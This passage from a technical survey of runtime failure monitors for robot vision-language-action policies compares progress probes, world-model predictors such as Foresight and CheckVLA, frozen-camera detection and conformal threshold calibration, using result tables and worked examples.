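The path score does better on average than the two methods that draw 32 samples, even though it adds no computation. It doesn't beat the probe in simulation. Rao and colleagues report an average lead over the probe of 0.69 to 0.64, but that average includes a physical robot for which the probe had only six training rollouts. Even in simulation the probe had only 32, half of them failures, so more data might well put it ahead. STAC scored 0.06 because π0.5 executed whole chunks on RoboCasa, which left no overlap to compare.

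The absolute rates should be read with some caution because longer rollouts give CUSUM more time to reach its threshold. With π0.5 on LIBERO, successful rollouts averaged 15.5 queries, while failed ones ran to limits of 28, 30 or 52. All the monitors had this advantage, so it affects the comparison between them less.

Because the velocity has a component for every number in the chunk, the score can also show which part of the action is uncertain. When an operator covered the left wrist camera of a two-armed robot, the left arm's score rose by two thirds, while the right arm's score barely changed.

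### Discrete and continuous policies

Simpler monitors use only the robot's commands. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, used a toolkit called SafeContract to test several of them on three small policies. VQ-BeT picks actions from a learned set of discrete codes, Diffusion Policy generates them from noise, and ACT outputs chunks of continuous actions. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy ran the same simulated pushing task, and ACT controlled two simulated arms. The table gives AUROC for scores computed over whole rollouts.

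| Score | VQ-BeT (discrete) | ACT (continuous chunks) | Diffusion Policy (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with a change of direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Smoothness between successive movements | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Violations of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Gupta concludes that discrete and continuous policies need different monitors, because a jump from one code to another produces a jerky command, while generation from noise smooths such jumps away. For jerk, the difference between VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy is large and comes from the same task, so it is probably real. But the test covered only one discrete policy and did not include OpenVLA or π0. The claim that no single monitor works for every policy is also hard to reconcile with the first row, where changes of direction were the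 best predictor for all three.

Speed limits predicted failure no better than chance with both continuous policies. This result may matter more in practice, because Gupta describes speed limits as the most common safety check in deployment code. They can still prevent damage, but they shouldn't also be used to detect failures.

The scores cover whole rollouts, so they don't show how early a monitor could have raised an alarm. A robot that has already failed and moves aimlessly until the time limit also changes direction a lot.

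### Confidently wrong policies

All these methods miss failures in which the policy consistently produces the same bad plan. In one rollout from Rao and colleagues, the robot should have turned off a stove burner but turned on a different one. The path score stayed low throughout. The part of the network that interprets the instruction made the mistake, and the action expert then carried it out. Drawing more samples wouldn't have helped, because every sample starts from the same misreading. The spread of the samples measures only how much the policy's plans vary, so it can't distinguish plans that consistently target the wrong burner from plans that consistently target the right one.

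A robot that stalls can also show little sign of failure in its actions. In Gupta's test, Diffusion Policy tended to fail by moving smoothly and then stopping, and a robot that repeats the same failed grasp also produces action chunks that agree with each other. Seligmann and colleagues found that their distance score tended to do better than the consistency score on tasks where the robot kept retrying in this way. Precise tasks are hard to monitor because an error of a few millimetres can be enough to miss a small microwave button, and Rao and colleagues found that the path score can't distinguish such a small deviation from ordinary noise.

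The share of failures that STAC misses depends on how the policy usually fails. Agia and colleagues found that it caught 99% of erratic failures in the box-closing task, but only 44% of failures when they tested it on changes that mainly led to consistent but useless behaviour. Adding a vision-language model that judged the robot's progress from the video raised detection in the second case to 93%, but also increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

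## Estimates of task progress

Progress monitors estimate how far a task has advanced and raise an alarm when it stops advancing or falls behind schedule. They can catch failures that don't show up as uncertainty in the policy's actions. For example, a policy that should turn off one burner may turn on another with no sign of uncertainty, but the first burner stays on. Many failing robots also keep moving, or freeze, without getting closer to the goal.

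Normalised progress is a number from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. No sensor measures it, so developers usually take a successful rollout of $T$ steps and label step $t$ with $t/T$, which gives step 30 of 100 the label 0.3. These labels are easy to compute, but they are accurate only if every step advances the task equally. An estimator also needs the instruction because, as *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out, the same observation can represent different amounts of progress in different tasks. Holding a cup nearly completes "pick up the cup" but is an early stage of "wash the cup and put it away".

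### Questioning a model about the video

Sentinel, the system from Agia and colleagues, uses a general vision-language model to classify the robot's progress instead of estimating it as a number. The model receives about one video frame per second, a detailed task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. It writes questions about the motion of the robot and the objects, answers them, predicts whether the robot will finish in time and returns "ok" or "failure". The model described the video more accurately when it wrote the questions than when they were supplied by hand.

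In the box-closing task, GPT-4o caught all the failures with familiar boxes, with a false-alarm rate of 11%, and 69% of the failures with unfamiliar boxes, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When given a single image instead of the video, it flagged every rollout as a failure. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, and the researchers queried it only twice per rollout. They consider this acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs immediate intervention, and they leave urgent failures to Sentinel's faster action monitor. Including the elapsed time in the prompt helps the model judge a slow robot, but some verdicts may then depend on elapsed time.

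### A reward model trained on robot videos

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trains a vision-language model to output progress directly, using more than a million recordings from people and 21 types of robot. After each video frame $t$, the model produces a probability $\hat{p}_{t,i}$ for each of ten progress levels $z_i$, and the estimate is the probability-weighted average $\hat{p}_t = \sum_i z_i\, \hat{p}_{t,i}$. The model uses only the current and earlier frames, so it can run during a rollout. It also estimates whether the task is complete.

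The label $t/T$ doesn't work for failed rollouts, because it would assign a progress of 1 to the final frame even if the cup were on the floor. For failures, the researchers instead train the model to predict which of two videos better completes the instruction. Some pairs contain a success and a failure of the same task, and others contain videos of two different tasks. In the remaining pairs, part of one video runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work.

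On recordings from new scenes, a version trained only on time labels gave successful rollouts a final progress estimate only 0.08 higher than unsuccessful ones. Adding these comparisons to the training raised the gap to 0.24 when they excluded failed rollouts and to 0.32 when they included them. A model can therefore learn to output rising values on successful videos without learning to recognise failure.

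Liang and colleagues compute the correlation between estimated progress and time over a sliding window, usually of five steps, and raise an alarm when it falls below −0.5. This works well after a drop or a spill, when the estimate falls sharply. In a stall, the correlation is undefined if the estimate stays exactly constant. If the estimate varies randomly around a constant, about one window in five will fall below −0.5 by chance, so the rule would catch most long stalls but could also raise an alarm during a harmless pause. Correlation also ignores the size of a change, so a steady decline from 0.50 to 0.49 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.10.

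In a zero-shot test on a physical robot, this method detected 77% of failures and raised no alarm on 70% of successes. The model can't sense contact forces or a weak grip, so it can detect such problems only once they become visible.

### Reading progress from the policy's activations

Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate progress with a linear probe on the activations of π0.5, using only successful demonstrations. They reverse the usual label, so that it gives the share of the task that remains:

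$$\zeta_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}$$

They run the policy on every observation in the demonstrations, take the activations at one layer and average them over all tokens to get a vector $z_t$. Linear regression then finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best predict the label:

$$\hat{\zeta}(o_t) = w^\top z_t + b$$

The estimate alone can't show whether the robot is late, so the monitor compares it with a schedule. If the $N$ successful demonstrations have lengths $T^1, \dots, T^N$, their mean length is $\mu_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n T^n$. A robot on schedule should have $1 - t/\mu_T$ of the task left at step $t$. The score is the difference:

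$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}(o_t) - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

A positive score means more of the task remains than expected. The monitor raises an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, and faster progress than expected never counts against the robot.

In an invented example, successful rollouts last 100 steps on average and the threshold is 0.25. The robot is on schedule until step 40, then freezes next to the cup. The camera image hardly changes after that, so the probe's estimate stays at 0.60.

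| Step | Estimated share remaining | Expected share remaining | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 66 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.26 (alarm) |

The alarm comes about $\delta\mu_T = 25$ steps after the stall begins. A robot that was 10 steps ahead of schedule would have to stall for 35 steps before the alarm. A setback can be detected sooner. If the robot drops the cup at step 40 and the activations again resemble those at the start, the estimate may jump to 0.90, and the score immediately reaches 0.30.

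The formula also limits how early an alarm can come. The estimated share remaining should rarely exceed 1, so the score at step $t$ should rarely exceed $t/\mu_T$. With a threshold of 0.25, the monitor will rarely raise an alarm in the first 25 steps, even if the robot knocks the cup off the table at step 5.

### The VLABench test

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 5,000 demonstrations of ten simulated VLABench tasks and kept the six on which it succeeded often enough to study. They used 300 successful demonstrations for the probe, 80% to fit it and 20% to set its threshold. The test set had 600 rollouts, 100 per task, half of them failures. They marked the onset of each failure by hand.

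The table gives AUROC for whole rollouts and for single moments. The last column shows results on tasks that the monitor didn't train on, averaged over the twenty splits of the six tasks.

| Monitor | Failures in training data | Time per score (ms) | Rollouts | Moments | Rollouts, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | no | 0.026 | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 |
| MLP from *SAFE* | yes | 0.12 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
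| LSTM from *SAFE* | yes | 0.18 | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 |
| logpZO on activations | no | 0.17 | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 |
| Action-chunk entropy | no | 1.1 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.843 |
| Robometer, as released | yes | 550 | 0.779 | 0.666 | |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | yes | 550 | 0.922 | 0.830 | |

The strongest argument for the probe is its result on tasks it hadn't been trained on. It kept almost all of its accuracy there, while logpZO, a distance score that also needs no failure data, lost most of its accuracy. On familiar tasks, the probe did no better than logpZO. The policy had trained on all six tasks, however, so the test doesn't show whether the probe would work on a task that is also new to the policy. The probe is faster than the other activation monitors, but this matters little in practice because all of them take a tiny fraction of the time of one policy query.

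The researchers who tested Robometer replaced the correlation-based alarm rule that Liang and colleagues proposed. They instead compared Robometer's progress estimates with its average progress curve on successful rollouts of each task. The scores therefore measure how useful the estimates are for detecting delay, and don't test the original rule.

The probe was worse than the MLP at separating single moments, with an AUROC of 0.788 compared with 0.894. The score itself is probably part of the reason. Right after a failure begins, the robot has barely fallen behind, so many moments after the onset still have low scores.

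The next table shows how this affects the alarms. Each monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the columns give the share of failures it has caught by each point in the rollout.

| Monitor | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| MLP from *SAFE* | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| LSTM from *SAFE* | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, as released | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
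| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Although its AUROC was above 0.9, at this setting the probe had detected only one failure in five by halfway through the rollout, and it missed more than a third entirely. The LSTM caught almost twice as many by the midpoint. It had the advantage of 300 failed rollouts in its training data, and it uses information from earlier steps, while the probe uses only the current activations and the step count. Since the probe's score rises with elapsed time even when its progress estimate doesn't change, a comparison with a score based only on elapsed time is needed to show how much the activations contribute.

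The probe may also share the policy's mistakes. If π0.5 misinterprets an instruction and works steadily on the wrong object, its activations may resemble those of a robot that is on schedule. An outside model interprets the instruction independently, so it may detect the error. In one example from Liang and colleagues, Robometer's progress estimate stayed low while a robot smoothly grasped the wrong object. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't break down their simulated results by type of failure, so it is unclear how often the probe misses such errors.

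### Action-trained and image-text features

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether learning to control a robot makes task progress easier to read from a model's activations. They trained the same kind of probe on the activations of PaliGemma, the 3-billion-parameter image-text model that π0.5 builds on, and on those of Robometer before and after fine-tuning on the VLABench rollouts. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the progress label that the probe explains on successful rollouts.

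| Source of the activations | $R^2$ for progress | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| PaliGemma | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Robometer, as released | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The 0.93 is for the same probe that scored 0.909 in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that π0.5 does better than PaliGemma because it learned to predict actions. But π0.5 had also been trained on 5,000 demonstrations from these tasks, and PaliGemma hadn't, so training on the simulator's images could account for some or all of the gap. A fairer comparison would use PaliGemma fine-tuned on the same images without the actions.

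PaliGemma reached an AUROC of 0.88 without any robot training, so much of the signal seems to be available in general image features. The fine-tuned Robometer predicted progress better than PaliGemma but detected failures worse, so accuracy on successful rollouts is a poor guide to choosing a monitor. A good monitor must also give sensible estimates in failed rollouts, which $R^2$ on successes doesn't measure.

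### Phases and completion

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan et al., 2026) estimates the current phase of a task instead of a percentage. For a robot that packs reels, the phases are picking up the reel, handing it to the other arm and placing it. The monitor also outputs the probability of failure and the probability that the task is complete. It uses only the instruction and images of eight recent moments from two or three cameras, so it needs no access to the policy. Each prediction takes 180–200 milliseconds.

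To reduce the need for labels, the researchers first train the image encoder on 25 hours of ordinary robot recordings, partly by predicting features of future images from the robot's commands. They then fine-tune the monitor on labelled episodes of four tasks. The table compares the monitor with Robometer fine-tuned on the same labels. The last two columns give average precision.

| Monitor | Labelled episodes | Phase accuracy | Completion | Failure |
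|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonitor | 52 | 93% | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Robometer | 52 | 89% | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| RoboMonitor | 100 | 94% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Robometer | 100 | 92% | 0.91 | 0.68 |

With 52 episodes, RoboMonitor was already good at recognising phases but much worse than Robometer at detecting failures. It overtook Robometer only with 100 episodes. Every episode contains normal phases, while failures are rare and varied, so learning to detect failures probably takes more examples.

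Phase estimates can also flicker, which would disrupt software that uses them to decide what the robot does next. In a version based on an ordinary vision-language model, the predicted phase changed without a real change 15% of the time. Ajith and colleagues reduced this to 5% by training on every moment in the input window and by penalising both abrupt changes and disagreement between overlapping windows.

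A phase has no fixed duration, so a slow approach doesn't make the estimate wrong. But a robot that never grasps the reel also stays in the picking phase. Unless the failure output detects the problem, the monitor needs a time limit for each phase. The method also assigns one phase to the whole robot, which doesn't work when two arms do different jobs at once.

### Progress as an output of the policy

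*LM-X* (Lou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) builds the progress estimate into a VLA with about 6 billion parameters. At each query, the network estimates progress from the images and instruction, then uses the estimate to generate actions. The estimate can therefore change what the robot does, unlike a probe, which only observes the policy.

The training target is a "return-to-go", the sum of all rewards from the current step to the end. Each step before the end costs one point, a successful ending costs nothing and a failed ending costs a large constant $C$. For a rollout that ends at step $T$, this gives

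$$R_t = \begin{cases} -(T-t) & \text{if the rollout succeeds} \\ -(T-t) - C & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

With 20 steps left, the target is −20 for a successful rollout and, if $C$ is 500, −520 for a failed one. The policy therefore learns from failures as well as successes, and its training data include more than 1,000 hours of failed rollouts. But every step of a failed rollout gets the same penalty, including the normal steps before the mistake.

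On seven tasks with physical robots, the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual return was 0.91. This is weak evidence that the prediction tracks real progress, because the actual return rises by one at every step, so a count of elapsed steps would have a correlation of 1.

Individual recordings are more informative. In one, the progress estimate fell as soon as the robot abandoned an object it was about to grasp. An estimate based only on elapsed time couldn't have done this. The estimate also fell when both grippers left the camera's view, and when the robot held a pear by its stem, even though the robot went on to complete the task. Lou and colleagues warn that a fall may reflect a blocked view rather than a real setback. They suggest using the progress estimate to detect stalls but didn't test this. The failure warnings they measured came from a separate estimate of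 action uncertainty.

### When elapsed time is a misleading label

*ProgressFlip* (2026) notes that elapsed time and real progress diverge in long tasks because some actions are harder than others and execution speeds vary. In the simplest case, a demonstrator pauses for five seconds and the time-based progress label keeps changing while the scene doesn't, so nearly identical images get different labels. During a rollout, the robot may also move very little for good reasons, such as aligning a plug with a socket.

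*Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) starts a recovery only after a sustained lack of progress, so brief pauses do not trigger one. It also counts the steps since progress last reached a new peak. This catches a robot that moves back and forth without net gain, even though its progress rises half the time.

Retries are harder to judge because they can end in success or failure. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a benchmark on physical robots, deducts half a point for each retry, so a rollout can succeed with a very low progress score. Graders stop a rollout after more than four failed retries in a row. A monitor that measures delay could easily raise an alarm on a rollout that would have succeeded on the next attempt.

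A successful rollout can include a long period of work that achieves nothing. In an example from *Grana* (2026), a robot loses a screw before inserting it, picks up a drill, holds it to the empty hole and puts it back. About 19 seconds after losing the screw, the robot starts to recover by picking it up again, and then finishes the step. Time labels would show steady progress because the rollout succeeded. *Grana* instead counts completed subtasks and keeps progress at 6/9 until the recovery begins.

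Repeated stages create a different problem for a probe that uses only the current observation. Suppose a robot must wipe a table five times and the table looks the same before each wipe. The correct labels for the share remaining are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, but the activations are nearly identical, so the best single prediction is the average of the labels, 0.6. At the start of the last wipe, the expected share is 0.2 but the probe still predicts 0.6, so the score is 0.4 and the monitor from the worked example would raise a false alarm.

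Large differences in the length of successful rollouts can delay failure detection even if the probe is perfect. A successful rollout of length $T$ ends with a score of $T/\mu_T - 1$. Suppose a task takes 60 steps when the cup is near and 140 when it is far away, with a mean of 100. The long successes end at 0.4, so the threshold must be at least that high to avoid flagging them. If the robot stalls halfway through the short version, at step 30, its score reaches 0.4 only at step 90, 30 steps after a normal rollout would have ended. The formula from Bhardwaj and colleagues averages the length over all demonstrations, but they don't specify whether each task gets its own mean. A shared mean would have the same effect if tasks differ a lot in length.

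One remedy is to divide the task into stages and estimate progress within each, though someone has to define the stages. Another is to learn relative progress, or whether one moment is further along than another. Reversed videos provide easy-to-make examples of lost progress, but they don't show what real failures look like. According to *ProgressFlip*, models trained on reversed videos tend to overestimate progress in unfamiliar states. Its method instead learns from human interventions during real rollouts.

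Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, use real setbacks without assigning them a percentage. If a cup falls and the robot picks it up again, nobody can say exactly how much progress the fall cost, but the fallen cup is clearly a worse state than those before and after. With predicted progress $p_a$ before the fall, $p_r$ after the recovery and $p_t$ in between, the training loss is

$$\ell(t) = \max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\big)^2$$

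If both reference values are 0.6 and the margin $m$ is 0.1, any prediction above 0.5 for the fallen cup incurs a loss. Normal successful rollouts still supply time labels, which set the overall scale. Nie and colleagues used the resulting model to reward robots during training. Average success on 40 LIBERO tasks was 18 percentage points higher than with a reward for completion alone. They didn't test the model as a runtime monitor, so it is unclear whether the same labels would reduce false alarms on pauses and retries.

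## Comparing events with a predicted future

A progress monitor compares the robot with a schedule for the whole task. A world model allows a more specific check because it predicts what the cameras should show next if the robot carries out its planned actions. The same image can then be normal or a sign of failure, depending on those actions. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object resting on a table, which is normal before a grasp or after a placement, but after a lift command means the robot missed the object.

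### What a world model predicts

An action-conditioned world model $\Psi$ takes the current view and the planned actions and predicts the view a moment later. Most monitors predict a compressed representation instead of pixels. An image encoder turns the view at step $t$ into a vector $z_t$, and the model predicts the vector $k$ steps later:

$$\hat{z}_{t+k} = \Psi(z_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1})$$

Training needs no labels, because every recording contains the later images.

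A monitor can measure how much the real image differs from the predicted one, which gives new evidence but only after the event. Alternatively, it can score the predicted future before the robot acts. This leaves time to stop the robot, but the prediction contains no information about this rollout beyond the current view and the planned actions.

### Checking the prediction against new images

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. For each image that arrives while the robot executes a chunk, it computes the distance between the predicted and actual vectors and rescales that distance using distances from successful rollouts. A small network turns the recent distances into a risk score.

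An invented example shows why one distance isn't enough. A robot lifts a cup 2 centimetres per step, and the cup slips back onto the table at step 3. Each prediction starts from the latest image and covers one step.

| Step | Predicted height (cm) | Observed height (cm) | Difference (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 4, the prediction starts from an image of a cup on the table and an empty gripper, so the model correctly predicts that the cup will stay there. The slip therefore produces only a brief spike. Contact, a blocked view and sensor noise also cause brief spikes in normal rollouts, so the network has to learn to distinguish those from the spike a slip causes.

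Liu and colleagues tested CheckVLA on RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated household tasks. With a threshold aimed at 5% false alarms, it caught 77.9% of failures in time. A version without the planned actions caught 48.6%, and one given shuffled actions caught 37.9%. This is good evidence that the planned actions help CheckVLA detect failures. Shuffled actions probably did worse than none because they create false expectations.

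### The model's own uncertainty

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a small world model only on successful runs. For each number in the next representation, the model outputs a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. They compared two scores, the prediction error, which requires the next image, and the average standard deviation, which is the model's own estimate of its uncertainty and is available immediately.

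The main test used recordings of a two-armed robot that a technician controlled remotely to plug in data-centre cables, so no learned policy was involved. Most failures were dropped cables. The uncertainty score classified 92.0% of the recordings correctly, the prediction error 87.9%, and logpZO, the distance score from Xu and colleagues, 89.3%. But the test set had only 7 normal and 9 failed recordings, so each recording accounts for about 6 percentage points, and the ranking could easily change with more data. Ward and colleagues suggest that the prediction error does worse because a prediction can be right by chance even in an unfamiliar situation.

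In one recording, the uncertainty rose sharply before the cable fell, while the grippers still visibly held it. It also rose during aborted grasp attempts, which weren't failures but were rare in the training data. The score therefore seems to measure novelty, at least in part, and has the same weakness as the distance scores. Ward and colleagues accept that it may flag harmless changes such as a new background colour.

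### Foresight on long tasks

Foresight computes a failure score from predicted futures. At each query, it uses V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model pretrained on internet video, to encode eight recent frames and predict the vector that should follow from the new action chunk. A small Transformer then computes the score from all the vectors predicted so far. The Transformer is trained only on outcome labels, with each rollout's label copied to every step.

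*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists Foresight and CheckVLA among monitors that compare predicted changes with observed ones, but Foresight never computes the difference between the two. Its classifier receives only the predictions, though these reflect what has happened because each new one starts from the latest images.

The table gives AUROC on three simulated benchmarks. ManiSkill-Long has four tasks, such as stacking six cubes, and in BEHAVIOR-1K a mobile robot does household chores. The last column gives the AUROC of a monitor that recognises only the task and scores every rollout by that task's failure rate. These values are calculated from the success rates that Zhang and colleagues list for each task, not measured in their experiments.

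| Benchmark | Average length (steps) | Foresight | Best other monitor | Task identity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 253 | 0.89 | 0.91 (LSTM from *SAFE*) | 0.86 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.84 | 0.83 (random network distillation) | 0.67 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.76 | 0.72 (LSTM from *SAFE*) | 0.50 |

The LIBERO-10 result is weak evidence of Foresight's ability to detect failures during a rollout. π0-FAST succeeded in all 50 rollouts of one task and in only one of 50 on another, so recognising the task is nearly enough to match Foresight. The BEHAVIOR-1K result is lower but more convincing, because half of the rollouts of every task failed. Foresight's advantage there was larger in balanced accuracy, 0.78 against 0.64 for the best other monitor. These accuracies are somewhat inflated for every method, because the researchers chose the calibration level that gave each method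 its best result.

Foresight doesn't use the policy's internals, so it can monitor a policy other than the one it was trained on. In simulation, a detector trained on π0-FAST had an AUROC of only 0.64 on OpenVLA, but a balanced accuracy of 0.90. With a fixed threshold on the same scores, that balanced accuracy would imply an AUROC of at least 0.80. But Foresight's threshold changes during the rollout, so much of the accuracy may come from elapsed time.

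### ReAP and the proposed action

*ReAP* combines an assessment of the present with a prediction. A detector, trained on outcomes, turns the current images into a vector $z_t$ and a risk score. A predictor then estimates how the first $H$ actions of the proposed chunk $A_t$ will change that vector:

$$\hat{z}_{t+H} = z_t + \Delta(o_t, A_t)$$

The detector's final layer also scores the predicted vector, so both risk scores are on the same scale. The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its own threshold.

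The main measure is time-weighted balanced accuracy. Each detected failure is weighted by the fraction of the rollout remaining when the alarm occurs, so an alarm halfway through counts as 0.5. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and Fast-WAM is another robot policy.

| Policy and benchmark | Detector alone | Predictor alone | Either alarm | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
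| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.622 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.758 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.578 |

By ordinary balanced accuracy, the combined monitor ranked first only with Fast-WAM, so its advantage elsewhere comes from earlier alarms. The main evaluation has no labels for when failures begin, but a supplementary analysis used a Qwen model to mark these onsets on LIBERO-10. Among the failures the monitor caught, its alarms preceded the onset on average by 8% of the rollout's length with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0. The researchers adapted the Qwen model's prompt from Park and colleagues, so these alarms too may follow a visible mistake.

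The predictor adds little to the detector and predicts only a short way ahead. Its horizon $H$ is one step for OpenVLA and ten for the other policies. With π0, extending $H$ from one step to ten raised the predictor's score only from 0.745 to 0.755, and extending it to 20 or 30 lowered the score to 0.736.

Two tests checked whether the proposed actions matter. With OpenVLA, replacing them with actions from another rollout of the same task reduced the predictor's score from 0.683 to 0.618, so the trained model does use them. Retraining the predictor with all actions set to zero reduced the score to 0.520, but this larger drop probably overstates the value of the actions. A predictor without actions could match the detector's 0.671 by leaving $z_t$ unchanged, so the much lower score suggests that this version trained badly.

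On three tasks held out of training, the combined monitor's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell to 0.68, compared with 0.66 for random network distillation.

### ContactGuard and the moment before a grasp

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) checks only one event, the closing of the gripper. The monitor scans each action chunk for a command to close. Half a second before the planned closure, it predicts one second ahead, to half a second after the closure. A linear probe estimates the probability of failure from the predicted vector, and the robot aborts the grasp if that probability is too high.

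The world model learns from unlabelled recordings, and the probe needs only about 250 labelled grasp attempts per task. Zheng and colleagues tested four kinds of grasp on a physical robot with single-task policies, and report no simulation results. The probe's AUROC was 0.90–0.97, compared with 0.83–0.86 for the same kind of probe on the current view.

A more demanding baseline is a probe that receives the current view and the planned actions but no prediction. ContactGuard's lead over this probe ranged from almost nothing for boxes to 0.10 for pencils. The world model computes its prediction from the same two inputs, so it can't add information about the attempt, but it can put that information in a form that a simple probe can learn from a few labels.

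ContactGuard covers only failures that the grasp itself decides. A robot that grasps the wrong object firmly would probably pass the check.

### Frozen camera images

Any monitor that uses camera images depends on those images being current. A software or communication fault can make a camera repeat the same frame while the robot keeps moving. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated this fault with π0.5 and GR00T on LIBERO. Freezing only the scene camera at the start reduced success to 6–9%, and freezing only the wrist camera reduced it to 0–4%.

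During the first 20 steps with a frozen wrist camera, the policy's commands pointed in almost the same direction as with live images (median cosine similarity 0.99–1.00), but by steps 50–79 the similarity was about zero. A frozen image can also lead to more violent motion than a black one. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82% of rollouts with a frozen wrist camera and in 3% with a black one.

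A novelty score can miss a frozen camera feed because the repeated frame looks ordinary. A probe on activations computed from that frame may also miss the fault. A monitor that only scores predicted futures starts every prediction from a position the robot has already left, so it may keep predicting a safe approach to an object the arm has already hit. Comparing predictions with the images that arrive later could reveal the fault, because the predicted movement never appears in them.

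*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison without a learned model of the future. It uses the joint angles and the robot's known geometry to calculate where the gripper should appear in each image and how it should move. It then looks for the gripper and its motion in the actual image, and also checks timestamps and similarity to earlier frames. A still image is normal if the joints are still, but suspicious if they have moved. *PATCH* (2026) instead looks for lasting changes in the area the arm is about to cross, and flags those that the robot's own motion doesn't explain.

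Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea with π0 in 2,000 simulated rollouts in which both cameras froze. Without protection, 3% succeeded and the rest failed without a controlled stop. With ActFovea, all 2,000 ended in what the paper calls timely safe failure. Once it confirms the fault, ActFovea stops using the images, may make one small reverse movement and then holds the arm still. The robot averaged 2.0 limited steps after detection, compared with 259 when the researchers disabled the stopping procedure. These counts exclude any movement between the freeze and its detection, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the arm avoids a collision.

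A simpler rule, which pauses the robot whenever timestamps or repeated images suggest old data, reduced success to zero when images were only three frames late, because it never let the robot continue. Under the same delay, ActFovea corrected for the lag and reached 86% success, compared with 76% for π0 alone. It also didn't reduce success with normal images, so it can't have stopped healthy rollouts often. However, the freeze test repeated a single frame, and a loop of old video with a moving arm might be harder to detect.

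### Costs and timing

Foresight takes 184 milliseconds per check on an H200, a data-centre graphics card, and almost all of that time is spent running the world model. It runs once per chunk, so a check can finish between queries, but a robot that takes 50 commands a second will execute about nine actions before the result arrives unless it waits. Smaller models shorten the delay. ContactGuard needs about 22 milliseconds, and *ReAP*'s predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the policy's own computation, though each team used different hardware.

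A world model is also a second learned model that can fail under the same conditions as the policy. If neither was trained on wet glasses, the policy may grip one too loosely while the world model predicts a secure grasp, and scoring that prediction would give no warning. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the world model may instead predict badly while the policy works well, and comparing the predictions with the real images would then raise a false alarm. Liu and colleagues state that CheckVLA's false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover such shifts in conditions.

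Comparing the prediction with the real image would reveal the wet glass slipping, but only once the glass is moving. This is soon enough if the glass slides back onto the table and the robot can try again, but too late to save the glass if the robot is holding it over a stone floor.

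## Turning a score into an alarm with a limited false-alarm rate

Using a monitor's score to stop the robot requires a threshold above which the robot stops. Many of the monitors described so far set this threshold by conformal calibration. Conformal calibration requires a target false-alarm rate and a set of successful rollouts, and it works for any distribution of scores.

### The ranking argument

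The developer first collects $n$ successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor. A constant threshold raises an alarm during a rollout only if the rollout's highest score exceeds it, so each rollout is reduced to one number:

$$M_i = \max_t s_t^{(i)}$$

The developer then sorts these maxima from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\gamma$ is the value at rank $k$:

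$$\gamma = M_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Suppose the policy now completes a new rollout with maximum $M$. The argument assumes that this rollout is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, which means that every ordering of the $n+1$ rollouts is equally probable. $M$ is then equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks, and it causes a false alarm only if it ranks above the threshold:

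$$P(M > \gamma) \le \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

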